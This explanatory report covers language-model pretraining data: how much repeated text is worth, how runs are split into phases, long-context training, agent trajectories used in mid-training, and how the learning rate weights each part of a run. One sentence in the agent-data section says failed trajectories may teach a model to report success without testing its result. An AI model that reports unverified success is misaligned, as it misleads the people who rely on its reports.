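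Microsoft AI trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter for this reason. It tests new architectures at 100 to 200, which it considers close to the optimum. MAI-Base-1 has 34.7 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens in its main phase, or about 865 per active parameter. The computation was

$$6 \times (34.7 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.2 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOPs}$$

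With the C4 constants, the best model for that much computation would have 230 billion parameters and be trained on 4.5 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.97, against 2.00 for a model with 34.7 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens. The smaller model's loss is about 1% higher, but it needs 6.6 times less computation to run. If each model processed 30 trillion tokens in use, the larger would need about $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, more than twice as many as its training took, and the smaller about $2.1 \times 10^{24}$. These figures illustrate the trade-off but do not predict MAI-Base-1's actual loss, because the constants come from much smaller models without a mixture-of-experts design, whereas MAI-Base-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 962 billion parameters in total.

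The table shows how far practice has moved. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA, largest (2023) | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA, smallest (2023) | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10²² |
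| Beam (2026) | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 1,017 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| MAI-Base-1 (2026) | 34.7 billion | 30 trillion | 865 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |

Other large open-weight models have similar totals. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4 on more than 32 trillion, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion.

These totals are only roughly comparable because each developer splits text into tokens differently. Microsoft's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens and Reflection AI's has 151,936. A larger vocabulary usually contains more whole words and long fragments, so the same page becomes fewer tokens. A trillion of Microsoft's tokens may therefore hold more text than a trillion of Reflection's, by an amount that varies with language and subject. The totals also include repeated text. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens came from 13.7 trillion unique ones,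 an average of 1.73 passes.

### A formula for repeated text

The Chinchilla formula treats every token as new. To correct this, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each further pass through a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before it. If a pass loses a fraction $\delta$ of its value, then $U$ unique tokens repeated $R$ times are worth

$$U\left[1 + (1-\delta) + (1-\delta)^2 + \dots + (1-\delta)^R\right]$$

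$R$ is the number of epochs minus one, so it is zero when the model sees each token once. For small $\delta$, this sum is close to an exponential curve:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right), \qquad R^{*} = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

$D'$ replaces $D$ in the Chinchilla formula and is the effective data, meaning the number of new tokens that would have been as useful. A matching discount applies to parameters beyond the optimal number for the unique data. Fitting both discounts to 182 runs, with models of 7 million to 9 billion parameters, gave an $R^{*}$ of 15.39, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the last. The first few repeats are almost as good as new text. Over the first 15 or so repeats, the repeated tokens are worth an average of 63% as much as new ones. However long training continues, $D'$ can never exceed $U(1 + R^{*})$, or 16.4 times the unique tokens.

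By this formula, four epochs on a dataset are worth one epoch on 3.7 times as much new text. In the largest direct test, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion. Four epochs then became a common rule of thumb for the maximum number of times to train on the same data.

MAI-Base-1 exceeded that for mathematics. Microsoft had about 0.3 trillion unique tokens in this pool, and the model went through them 5.28 times on average, so $R$ is 4.28:

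$$D' = 0.3 + 0.3 \times 15.39 \times \left(1 - e^{-4.28/15.39}\right) \approx 1.42 \text{ trillion}$$

The model processed 1.58 trillion tokens of mathematics, so repetition reduced their value by about a tenth. Another pass would still be worth about three quarters as much as new text.

### Why the constant may not transfer

This estimate depends on a constant that varies between sets of experiments. Lovelace and colleagues refitted it to their own runs on FineWeb and to the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues published. They also varied weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters slightly towards zero at each step, which makes the training text harder to memorise. The last two columns below apply each constant to Microsoft's mathematics.

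| Data and method | $R^{*}$ | Effective tokens after 5.28 passes | Value of 8 passes, in passes of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, original formula | 15.4 | 1.42 trillion | 6.6 |
| C4, same runs, without the discount for parameters | 2.9 | 0.97 trillion | 3.7 |
| C4, refitted, without that discount | 23.8 | 1.48 trillion | 7.1 |
| FineWeb, ordinary weight decay | 7.8 | 1.29 trillion | 5.6 |
| FineWeb, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 1.41 trillion | 6.5 |

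The first three rows all come from the C4 experiments, so the fitting method accounts for much of the variation. The fourth row is probably closest to Microsoft's settings, because both used a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0002. But Microsoft also used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training and likewise discourages memorisation.

How often data can be repeated may also depend on the size of the dataset. The 2025 paper *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* supports its title with a mathematical analysis of linear regression, a simpler kind of model, and with experiments on language models. If this holds at 300 billion tokens, a constant fitted on small datasets overstates how much is lost by repeating Microsoft's mathematics data.

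### When repetition does harm

A more basic problem is that in the 2023 formula extra passes can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and predicts new text worse, which researchers call overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs and left the clear cases out of their fit. Lovelace and colleagues instead count repeated tokens in full and add a penalty:

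$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{[U(1+R)]^{\beta}} + P\,\frac{RN}{U}$$

$P$ is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the supply of unique text grows. In runs with ordinary weight decay, this version explained 95% of the variation in loss among models trained for several epochs, compared with 58% for the exponential discount. Strong weight decay cut $P$ by about 70% but made single-epoch models worse, so it helps only when text is scarce enough.

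The penalty changes the advice on how to spend extra computation. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended increasing the number of epochs slightly faster than model size. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and, beyond some point, fewer epochs. They tested this by training the model obtained from each formula for 500 million unique tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs.

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity (lower is better) |
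|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

They trace the disagreement to constants borrowed from the Chinchilla study. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff's single-epoch runs. Once they refitted them, the discount for excess parameters practically vanished and the old formula also favoured larger models. This explains the fitted formulas well, but one direct result still favours a smaller model. In a run with over 400 times as much computation and 25 billion unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model 27% smaller than Chinchilla's recommendation, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss.

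Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided part of this dispute by measuring the value of repeats directly. For each model size, they trained for a single pass on datasets of different sizes, then used those results to find how much new text would give the same loss as a repeated run. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare this way ended with a higher loss than a single pass through the same text, an outcome the 2023 formula cannot represent.

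In these experiments, the extra loss depended almost entirely on $RN/U$, the same quantity as in Lovelace's penalty. This dependence explains why earlier studies seemed to disagree about large models. With 1 billion unique tokens for every model, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the unique data grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed close to 4 on web text. A larger model therefore needs fewer epochs only if there is no more unique text to train it on.

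The second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text in all their main tests. The number of epochs at which repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones was

$$\text{epochs} \approx 2.7 \left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

The formula gives four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300, the highest ratio tested. Extending it to MAI-Base-1's 865 tokens per parameter gives about 14 epochs, or about 7 if only the 1.58 trillion tokens of mathematics are counted. Microsoft's 5.28 epochs is below both, but the formula comes from models of up to 361 million parameters that were trained without weight decay and repeated their whole dataset.

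It is also unclear whether $N$ should count only MAI-Base-1's active parameters or all of them. For its mathematics pool, $RN/U$ is about 0.5 with active parameters and about 14 with all of them. Chai and Xiong's formula predicts negligible harm from repetition at 0.5 and severe harm at 14. Their models used all their parameters for every token, so the results don't show which count is right.

Repeating each block of text several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole dataset before starting again. Splitting the same words into different tokens on each pass helped when there were eight or more passes, but made results worse when there were four or fewer. Code could also be repeated less than prose. In one set of runs, 12 passes were still better than one for web text but clearly worse for code.

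### Scarce text in a larger mixture

Most of these experiments repeated all their data, whereas MAI-Base-1's mathematics was mixed with other text, much of it new. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this case in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. They combined a limited supply of German, mathematics or other specialised text with an unlimited supply of general text. The best number of passes through the scarce text increased with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. They attribute this to the constant supply of new general text, which keeps the model from overfitting to the repeated text.

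Chai and Xiong's results support this. When only part of the data was repeated, their formula for repeating whole datasets overestimated the harm about fourfold, so 5.28 passes through a pool that made up about 5% of the run looks cautious. But Sedova and colleagues chose the number of passes that gave the lowest loss on the scarce subject alone. A developer that also cares about other subjects may prefer fewer passes, since every repeated page of mathematics takes the place of other text.

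Loosening a quality filter can work better than repeating the data that passes its strictest setting. In the same study, training on the top 1% of a web collection by quality score never gave the best results at any stage of a long run. The top 5% did best at first, then the top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%.

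### Training with little data and abundant computation

If computation keeps growing faster than the supply of text, developers may care less about saving computation than about getting the best possible model from a fixed dataset. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, mostly with 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs tuned for each.

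Much stronger weight decay, more than 30 times the usual value for the largest models, removed this problem. Loss then fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated minimum of 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their outputs reduced loss further. Three models with 300 million parameters each, averaged this way, had a lower loss than the estimated minimum for a single model of any size. The researchers estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result of combining larger models with larger groups.

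Running several models for each answer takes a lot of compute, but a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the improvement. In a test of further training on mathematics, a group of models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed the standard method on the full 73 billion. These results suggest that models could learn a good deal more from scarce text than they do with current methods. They do not yet show that the same gains are possible at frontier scale, as Microsoft's mathematics pool alone is 1,500 times the size of the main dataset in these experiments.

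### Caps on repetition and realistic small runs

Developers currently handle this uncertainty by limiting repetition. Microsoft capped each dataset at eight repetitions when it searched for its mixture. Reflection repeated its best English web pages about twice at most and weaker ones less often, for an average of 1.5 passes. In its tests, this was about 10% more compute-efficient than repeating all the selected pages equally.

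For mid-training, Microsoft limited how often it repeated each source according to signs of memorisation. It compared two checkpoints from the main phase on held-out text from each source and calculated how much of the improvement came from tokens that the model predicted with a probability above 99%. If the total loss on a source fell by 100 units and 60 of them came from such tokens, the source would score 60% and get a stricter limit than one that scored 20%. The measure is imperfect because highly repetitive text, such as boilerplate code, shows the same pattern. But unlike a fixed number of passes, it bases the limit on what the model has learned.

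Repetition also complicates the small runs that developers use to test datasets. If Reflection tested a model with 1 billion active parameters at Beam's ratio of tokens to parameters, the run would use about 1 trillion tokens, including 0.36 trillion of code. Drawing from the full pool of 3.65 trillion code tokens, the test would not need to repeat any, although Beam's training made 2.32 passes over the code. A small but excellent dataset would then look better in the test than in the final run, which would use up its tokens and have to repeat them.

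Reflection addresses this with data-limited subsampling, which shrinks every source in proportion to the length of the run. In this example, the test would have only 0.16 trillion unique tokens of code and would go through them 2.32 times, as Beam did. Microsoft does the same in its small runs. Chai and Xiong's results partly support this method. If the number of epochs and the ratio of tokens to parameters stay the same, so does $RN/U$, and so does most of the predicted harm from repetition. But at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they found that heavy repetition of half the data harmed a 1.2-billion-parameter model 21% to 33% less than a 45-million-parameter one. Small tests may therefore make repetition look somewhat worse than it will be in the large run.

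### How much human text is left

Forecasts of a text shortage have been too early and very uncertain. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues cited an estimate that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens after allowing for quality and repetition, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032.

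The stock of web text grows by 3% a year, while computation for pretraining grows fourfold each year, according to figures cited by Kim and colleagues. If the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant, four times the computation requires twice as many tokens. At this pace, a developer that starts with 30 trillion tokens would need 240 trillion after three years, while web text would have grown by only 9%. Developers would reach the limit of available text sooner with a higher ratio of tokens to parameters, and later if computation grew more slowly.

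The supply of text also differs widely between subjects, which a single total doesn't show. MAI-Base-1 went through its general web text only 0.55 times on average, so Microsoft still had plenty left. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists mathematics, high-quality code, medical data and languages other than English among the areas where data is acutely scarce. Developers can add model-written text, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective supply even for natural-language tasks, but neither gives Microsoft more human-written mathematics. If Microsoft doubled its token budget and kept the same share for mathematics, the average number of passes over that data would rise from 5.28 to 10.6, above its own limit of eight. To stay within the limit, it would need about 0.4 trillion unique tokens of mathematics, up from 0.3 trillion.

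## How a run is divided into phases

Most large runs begin with a long phase of broad text, continue with a shorter phase with more selected and technical text, and finish with a phase of long inputs. At each boundary the developer can change the mixture, the learning rate and the input length, which is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. A developer with little text on a subject has to decide when in the run to use it, as well as how often.

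The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a simple version of this sequence. Alibaba first trained on over 30 trillion tokens of general text, in inputs of 4,096 tokens. It then used about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens, with larger shares of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. In this second phase, it kept the input length the same but lowered the learning rate faster. Finally, it trained on hundreds of billions of tokens in inputs of 32,768.

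Two other technical reports give more detail about the boundaries between phases. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers an open model with 55 billion active parameters, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), from the South Korean telecommunications company SK Telecom, covers one with 33 billion. The table compares their token budgets with those of four other runs, including LLM-jp-4, from a Japanese research project. K stands for 1,024 tokens, T for trillion and B for billion. The last column is calculated from the token counts.

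| Model | Broad phase | Selected phase | Long-context phase | Longest input in training | Share of tokens after the broad phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | over 30T | about 5T | hundreds of billions | 32K | about 15% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 15T | 5T | 33B | 1,024K | 25% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 30T | 3.4T | 150B | 256K | 11% |
| K2-Horizon flagship | 15.1T | 1.1T | 820B | 512K | 11% |
| A.X K2 | 6.4T | 1.4T | 360B | 128K | 22% |
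| LLM-jp-4 | 6.3T | 4.2T | – | – | 40% |

The three columns fit some runs better than others. MAI-Base-1 and K2-Horizon already used longer inputs in the selected phase (64K and 32K tokens). Their developers call everything after the broad phase mid-training, while Alibaba, NVIDIA and SK Telecom count their selected phases as pretraining. A comparison of "pretraining budgets" can therefore include 5 trillion tokens of selected text for one model but leave out 3.4 trillion for another.

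### When developers switch

Practical constraints shaped some of these boundaries as much as planning did. NVIDIA adopted a two-phase design that Feng and colleagues had proposed in 2024, and changed the mixture after 15 trillion tokens. It had intended a longer run, but training diverged twice, meaning that the loss began to rise instead of falling. NVIDIA traced the first divergence, at about 8 trillion tokens, to a less precise number format in one part of the calculation, but never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion. Going back to the 15-trillion-token checkpoint and lowering the learning rate from there reduced the problem, so NVIDIA cut the run to 20 trillion tokens, which is partly why the switch came exactly three quarters of the way through.

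The Institute of Foundation Models started training its flagship model before all its data pipelines were ready. After 7.05 trillion tokens, it switched to an updated mixture that had more web text and replaced some source code with worked programming solutions. It chose this second mixture so that the two parts together would match the mixture of its other models. The table counts both parts as one broad phase because the change made up for missing data and was not meant to raise quality towards the end of training.

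SK Telecom had a fixed budget of about 70 days on 512 GPUs, enough to train on about half of its 16.2 trillion candidate tokens. It had prepared a first stage of about 8 trillion tokens but ended it after 6.4 trillion. It kept the learning rate constant during this stage, so it could start lowering the rate at any point. Microsoft AI had less freedom because MAI-Base-1's learning rate followed a preset curve that reached its minimum at 30 trillion tokens.

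### From broad text to selected text

SK Telecom selected its web text more strictly in the second stage than in the first. In the first stage, one classifier scored each page's educational value from 0 to 4, and another sorted pages into 26 everyday subjects such as travel, health and finance. The second stage added a score for difficulty and replaced the everyday subjects with 14 academic and professional fields. Each field had its own threshold. SK Telecom raised the thresholds for the second stage but kept them lower in fields that depend on rare facts, because a single threshold would have removed most of those facts.

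Of 9.1 trillion tokens of English web text, 3.68 trillion (40%) passed the first selection and 0.22 trillion (2.4%) passed the second. Of 1.37 trillion Korean tokens, 1.12 trillion (82%) passed the first and 0.06 trillion (4%) passed the second. The developers accepted much lower-quality Korean pages in the first selection, probably because they had so few to choose from.

The next table gives the composition of each stage in percent. The last column is an estimate for the whole run, assuming that the 6.4 trillion tokens of the first stage had the composition planned for all 8 trillion. A dash means SK Telecom did not count the category separately at that stage, so some estimates are minimums.

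| Category | Stage 1 (6.4T) | Stage 2 (1.4T) | 32K stage (0.22T) | 128K stage (0.14T) | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 69.9 | 25.8 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 59.8 |
| Code | 8.6 | 18.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| Academic papers | 16.7 | 14.6 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| Other science and engineering | – | 5.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Books | 0.7 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Questions and answers | – | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
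| Instructions with responses | 3.5 | 22.5 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 7.0 |
| Reasoning | – | 3.1 | 26.3 | 22.2 | 1.6 |
| Agent data | – | – | 15.1 | 25.6 | 0.8 |
| Long documents | – | – | 11.9 | 12.8 | 0.5 |
| Other | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

At the first boundary, web text falls from 70% to 26% of the mixture. Instruction data and code take up most of the difference, while the share of academic papers hardly changes. But whether code increases depends on how it is counted. In a second breakdown in the same report, by language, code falls from 8.3% in the first stage to 7.4% in the second. Much of the added material is probably code with enough English around it to count as English.

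NVIDIA changed its mixture less. Web text, including pages rewritten by a language model, fell from about 49% of the broad phase to about 38% of the quality phase. The company also filtered its PDF documents for quality and gave them more weight.

In most of these runs, the mixture and the learning rate change together. The table gives the learning rates in millionths, with an arrow where the rate falls during the phase. The last column gives the share of training tokens that come after the broad phase, with each token weighted by the average learning rate of its phase.

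| Model | Broad phase | Selected phase | Long-context phase | Weighted share after the broad phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 250 | 250 → 2.5 | 2.5 | 10% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 200 → 20 | 20 → 10 | 1 | 1.5% |
| K2-Horizon flagship | 140 | 140 → 14 | 14 | 4% |
| A.X K2 | 220 | 220 → 70 | 70 → 22, then 22 | 13% |

For MAI-Base-1, the broad phase contributes $30 \times 110 = 3{,}300$ units, because the learning rate averages 110 over the curve. The selected phase contributes $3.4 \times 15 = 51$, and the long-context phase almost nothing. K2-Horizon uses the same fraction of its tokens after the broad phase as MAI-Base-1, but its parameters can move considerably further in those later phases. This is because the Institute of Foundation Models ended the broad phase at the full learning rate, averaged the parameters of the last four checkpoints, and raised the rate to its peak again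 before letting it fall.

The weighted share is only a rough guide to the influence of the late data. No later training overwrites what the model learns at the end, and weight decay gradually shrinks the contribution of early steps. Small steps can also improve the model substantially, and loss drops sharply during annealing. A lower final learning rate does not always produce a better finished model. Microsoft AI reduced the rate to a tenth of its peak by the end of the broad phase, instead of the more common hundredth, because the model then did better after reinforcement learning.

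### Microsoft's mid-training mixture

Microsoft AI took all the mid-training text for MAI-Base-1 from the corpus of the main phase, so the data mixtures of the two phases differ only in the weight given to each source and the text selected from it. For mid-training, the company raised science and mathematics from 21.2% to 35%, kept code at about 55%, and gave the remaining 10% to general web pages, books, other PDFs and multilingual text.

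Both mid-training phases had these weights, and together they lasted 3.55 trillion tokens. The share of science and mathematics in the whole run is therefore

$$\frac{0.212 \times 30 + 0.35 \times 3.55}{30 + 3.55} = \frac{6.36 + 1.24}{33.55} \approx 22.7\%$$

| Group | Main phase | Mid-training | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 21.2% | 35% | 22.7% |
| Code | 54.6% | 55% | 54.6% |
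| Everything else | 24.2% | 10% | 22.7% |

Mid-training raises the share of science and mathematics over the whole run by only 1.5 percentage points. The last 3.55 trillion tokens include 1.24 trillion from these subjects, which is 0.49 trillion more than the 0.75 trillion they would have included if Microsoft had kept the old mixture weights.

The text used at the end of training changes much more. In the main phase, about 28 million of the 134 million tokens in each batch came from science and mathematics, and 32 million came from general text, meaning everything outside science, mathematics and code. In mid-training, the numbers were 47 million and 13 million. The ratio of science and mathematics to general text rose from 0.9 to 3.5.

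These percentages don't show how documents were selected within each group. Microsoft AI filtered some of its science sources, mainly PDFs, with a rule based on Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. A document had to be technically correct, show at least intermediate depth of reasoning, and reach the taxonomy's analysis level. A table of melting points would fail, but an explanation of why they differ might pass.

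Microsoft sorted code repositories into three quality tiers and chose which file types to keep in each. It kept web page layouts and vector images in the best repositories, where they usually belong to larger projects, and removed them from the weaker ones. In the main phase, Microsoft had joined all the files of a repository into one sequence, but here it also presented some files individually. This improved predictions on the company's own tests of isolated files.

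### Lengthening the input

Developers leave long inputs to the end of the run because each token in them takes more computation. In an ordinary attention layer, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it. That averages about 2,000 comparisons per token in an input of 4K tokens, and over 500,000, or 256 times as many, in an input of 1,024K. Some designs restrict most layers to nearby tokens, which reduces the extra computation but doesn't eliminate it.

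Many models also need an adjustment to the way they represent positions. A common method, rotary position encoding, rotates pairs of numbers inside the model by an angle that grows with the token's position. At position $m$, pair $i$ of a vector with $d$ numbers turns by

$$m \times b^{-2i/d}$$

The constant $b$ is the base. Even the slowest pair completes a full turn within $2\pi b$ tokens, which is about 63,000 for a base of 10,000. Beyond that distance, positions become harder to tell apart. The Qwen Team and SK Telecom both raised the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 for their long-context phases, which increases that distance to about 6.3 million tokens. The Institute of Foundation Models started with a base of 500,000 and ended with 10 million.

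Training on longer inputs is of little use if short, unrelated documents fill them. A window of 32,768 tokens has room for 16 unrelated articles of 2,000 tokens each, but the first article doesn't help the model predict the last. The Qwen Team therefore took three quarters of the text in this phase from documents of 16,384 to 32,768 tokens, each long enough to fill at least half the window, and the remaining quarter from documents of 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

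Microsoft AI kept the same mixture and only cut the text into longer pieces. In the main phase, with inputs of 16,384 tokens, a textbook of 60,000 tokens would take up at least four pieces, and the model could not use the first chapter to predict the last. At 65,536 tokens, the whole book fits into one input. Repacking thus creates long training examples from documents already in the corpus. Microsoft AI also tried raising the weight of long documents and changing the balance of subjects, but neither brought a meaningful improvement.

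This result may not apply to every corpus. More than half of MAI-Base-1's text is code, and Microsoft AI joined files from the same repository into long sequences and kept records of code changes up to 256K tokens long. A corpus of mostly web pages contains fewer long documents, so a rule like Alibaba's could make a bigger difference there.

To find out how much long-context training is necessary, Microsoft AI measured the loss on the last 16K tokens of long extracts from its own code as it gave the model more of the preceding text. A model that can use distant text should predict those tokens better as the extract grows. For models trained on long inputs, the loss fell steadily up to 256K tokens. Models without this training did worse once the extract was more than about twice as long as their training inputs.

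Microsoft then compared five small models. Four were each mid-trained on a trillion tokens, with inputs of 16K, 32K, 64K or 128K. The fifth was trained on a trillion tokens at 32K and then about 100 billion at 256K. On 128K inputs, it predicted as well as the model mid-trained entirely at that length, and all five were about equal on short inputs. In another test, most of the improvement came in the first 1% to 10% of the long-context steps. The company concludes that the model has already learned most of what it needs and only has to adapt to the new positions.

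These results suggest that MAI-Base-1 used more tokens than necessary, both in its long-context phase (150 billion, or 140 billion by another figure in the same report) and at an input length of 64K (3.4 trillion). Microsoft AI says it was being cautious because its tests had mostly measured prediction, and it knew less about how input length would affect reinforcement learning. NVIDIA needed only 33 billion training tokens to extend its model to inputs of a million tokens.

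Training only on long inputs can weaken a model on short ones. NVIDIA therefore used inputs of 1,024K tokens in 92% of the training steps and 4K in the other 8%. Every step processed the same number of tokens, in either 24 long inputs or 6,144 short ones. NVIDIA tried different data for the short inputs and got the best results with worked examples in mathematics and code. Over the whole phase, 46% of the data was special long-context data, and 54% came from the quality phase.

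A.X K2 has a similar composition, though its table doesn't show this directly. From the second stage to the 32K stage, web text, code, papers, books and instruction data each fall to 48% of their earlier share. The 32K mixture is therefore 48% second-stage mixture and 52% new material; for the 128K mixture, the figures are 41% and 59%. The second-stage portion is meant to preserve what the model has already learned.

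Developers can also assign documents to phases by length. The Institute of Foundation Models generated 124 million solutions to programming tasks. It used those of up to 15,500 tokens in the broad phase and kept the longer ones, which total 543 billion tokens, for mid-training.

A model can be less reliable on long inputs than on short ones, even within the length it was trained on. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine facts in a long text. After its first stage of training at a length of 512K tokens, K2-Horizon's flagship scored 98% on RULER at 4K tokens and 91% at 128K. Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model scored 95% at 64K and 77% at 1,024K.

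### Changing the mixture step by step

A developer can also change the mixture step by step over the run, without a sharp boundary between phases. Motif 3's mixture, for example, grows this way from 19 datasets to 57.

Developers change the mixture gradually partly because a sudden switch can disturb training. When the Institute of Foundation Models changed the mixture midway through its broad phase, it lowered the learning rate almost to zero and raised it again over 1,000 steps to let the model stabilise on the new data. The loss averaged 0.88 just before the switch and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it. Part of this jump is harmless, since the new text may be harder to predict. The developers had also discarded the optimiser's record of recent updates, so the jump doesn't measure the effect of the mixture alone.

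Raising the share of scarce text gradually, instead of in a short final phase, means either using more of that text or starting with a lower share. If Microsoft had raised the share of science and mathematics evenly from 21.2% to 35% over all 33.55 trillion tokens, the average share would have been 28.1%, and the run would have needed 9.4 trillion tokens of these subjects instead of 7.6 trillion. It would have passed over the 2.5 trillion unique tokens 3.8 times on average, up from 3.0. To end at 35% without using any more of this text, the run would have had to start at about 10% instead of 21.2%.

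A gradual schedule also makes it harder to try several endings from one saved model, because there is no single point at which to compare them and any change to the schedule may mean repeating more of the run.

### Agent data before post-training

Some developers now also use the long-context phase to introduce material that used to belong to post-training. The Institute of Foundation Models, for example, added agent trajectories to K2-Horizon's training as soon as it began to lengthen the input. An agent trajectory is a record of a model carrying out a task with tools, including the user's request, the model's reasoning and commands, the output of each command and the final result. The trajectories appeared both as plain documents and formatted as conversations with an assistant, alongside long documents, instructions and reasoning.

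Agent trajectories suit this phase because they are long. In one of the institute's methods, a teacher model works through a series of past changes to a software project, one at a time. The developers then join its work into one coding session, which can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. The new model learns from the session as a single document, although the teacher never has to handle it all at once. In another method, an adviser model helps the teacher with tasks it had failed. The adviser has access to the reference solution and hidden tests, and inserts hints into the teacher's reasoning without giving away the answer. This raised the share of tasks with a successful trajectory from 54% to 73%.

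As with its synthetic mathematics, the Institute of Foundation Models left many trajectories unchecked. It repeated the correct trajectories in the final training phase. The institute argues that failed attempts can also teach useful habits, such as exploring a project, planning and recovering from errors. But they may also contain bad habits, such as reporting success without testing the result, and the institute's automatic checks of format and behaviour can catch only the faults its developers anticipated.

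SK Telecom used much less agent data, about 69 billion tokens by the figures above. That is under 1% of all the tokens in the run, but about 36 billion of them came in the last 140 billion, where they made up a quarter of the mixture. Its instruction data came earlier and made up more than a fifth of the second stage. NVIDIA included post-training-style examples in both of its main phases. Microsoft AI, by contrast, began reinforcement learning with a model that had never trained on another model's reasoning.

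The practice makes it harder to compare base models. After mid-training, K2-Horizon's flagship scored 92.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about form, such as a word limit. Three of the four finished models the Institute of Foundation Models tested alongside it scored slightly lower. The institute warns that its intermediate models have an advantage over ordinary base models but a disadvantage against fully post-trained ones.

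The flagship's scores also changed unevenly over the four stages of mid-training. From the end of the first stage to the end of the last, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 89.1% to 89.5%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 70.7% to 84.9%, and on the 2026 AIME from 81.3% to 92.5%. In these stages, the model mostly improved at working through problems and following instructions. The mixture, the input length and the amount of training all changed from stage to stage, so it is impossible to tell from the scores how much the agent data contributed.

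## Whether the order of the data changes the result

Developers put their best text last because they expect the model to retain it better. Models trained this way usually improve, but that could be because the selected text came late or because the run contained more of it. Controlled tests that separate these two effects suggest that the composition of the data matters more than its order. They also show that a given order can help or hurt depending on how the learning rate changes during the run.

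### How the learning rate weights each part of a run

At each training step, a program computes the gradient $g_t$, the direction in which the loss on the current batch would rise fastest, and moves the parameters $\theta$ the opposite way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

*How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun et al., 2025) describes the learning rate as an implicit weight on the data. A batch shown at a tenth of the peak rate moves the parameters about a tenth as far as it would at the peak. Each batch is only a small sample of the text, so its gradient is noisy. Small steps at the end of training average out this noise and lower the loss, but they also limit how much the model learns from the text it sees then.

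Early updates also lose influence because weight decay shrinks them slightly at every later step. If $\lambda$ is its strength, an update from step $t$ finishes the run with a size proportional to

$$c_t = \eta_t \prod_{s>t} (1 - \eta_s \lambda)$$

The table applies this formula to the broad phases of two large runs, using their published settings. The Institute of Foundation Models kept the learning rate constant for K2-Horizon's flagship. Microsoft AI lowered the rate in its run along a cosine curve, which falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. An update made at the peak rate in the last step would count as 100%. The figures leave out the warm-up and all later phases.

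| Point in the broad phase | K2-Horizon flagship, constant rate | MAI-Base-1, cosine curve |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 9% |
| One quarter | 3% | 22% |
| Half | 10% | 30% |
| Three quarters | 32% | 20% |
| End | 100% | 10% |

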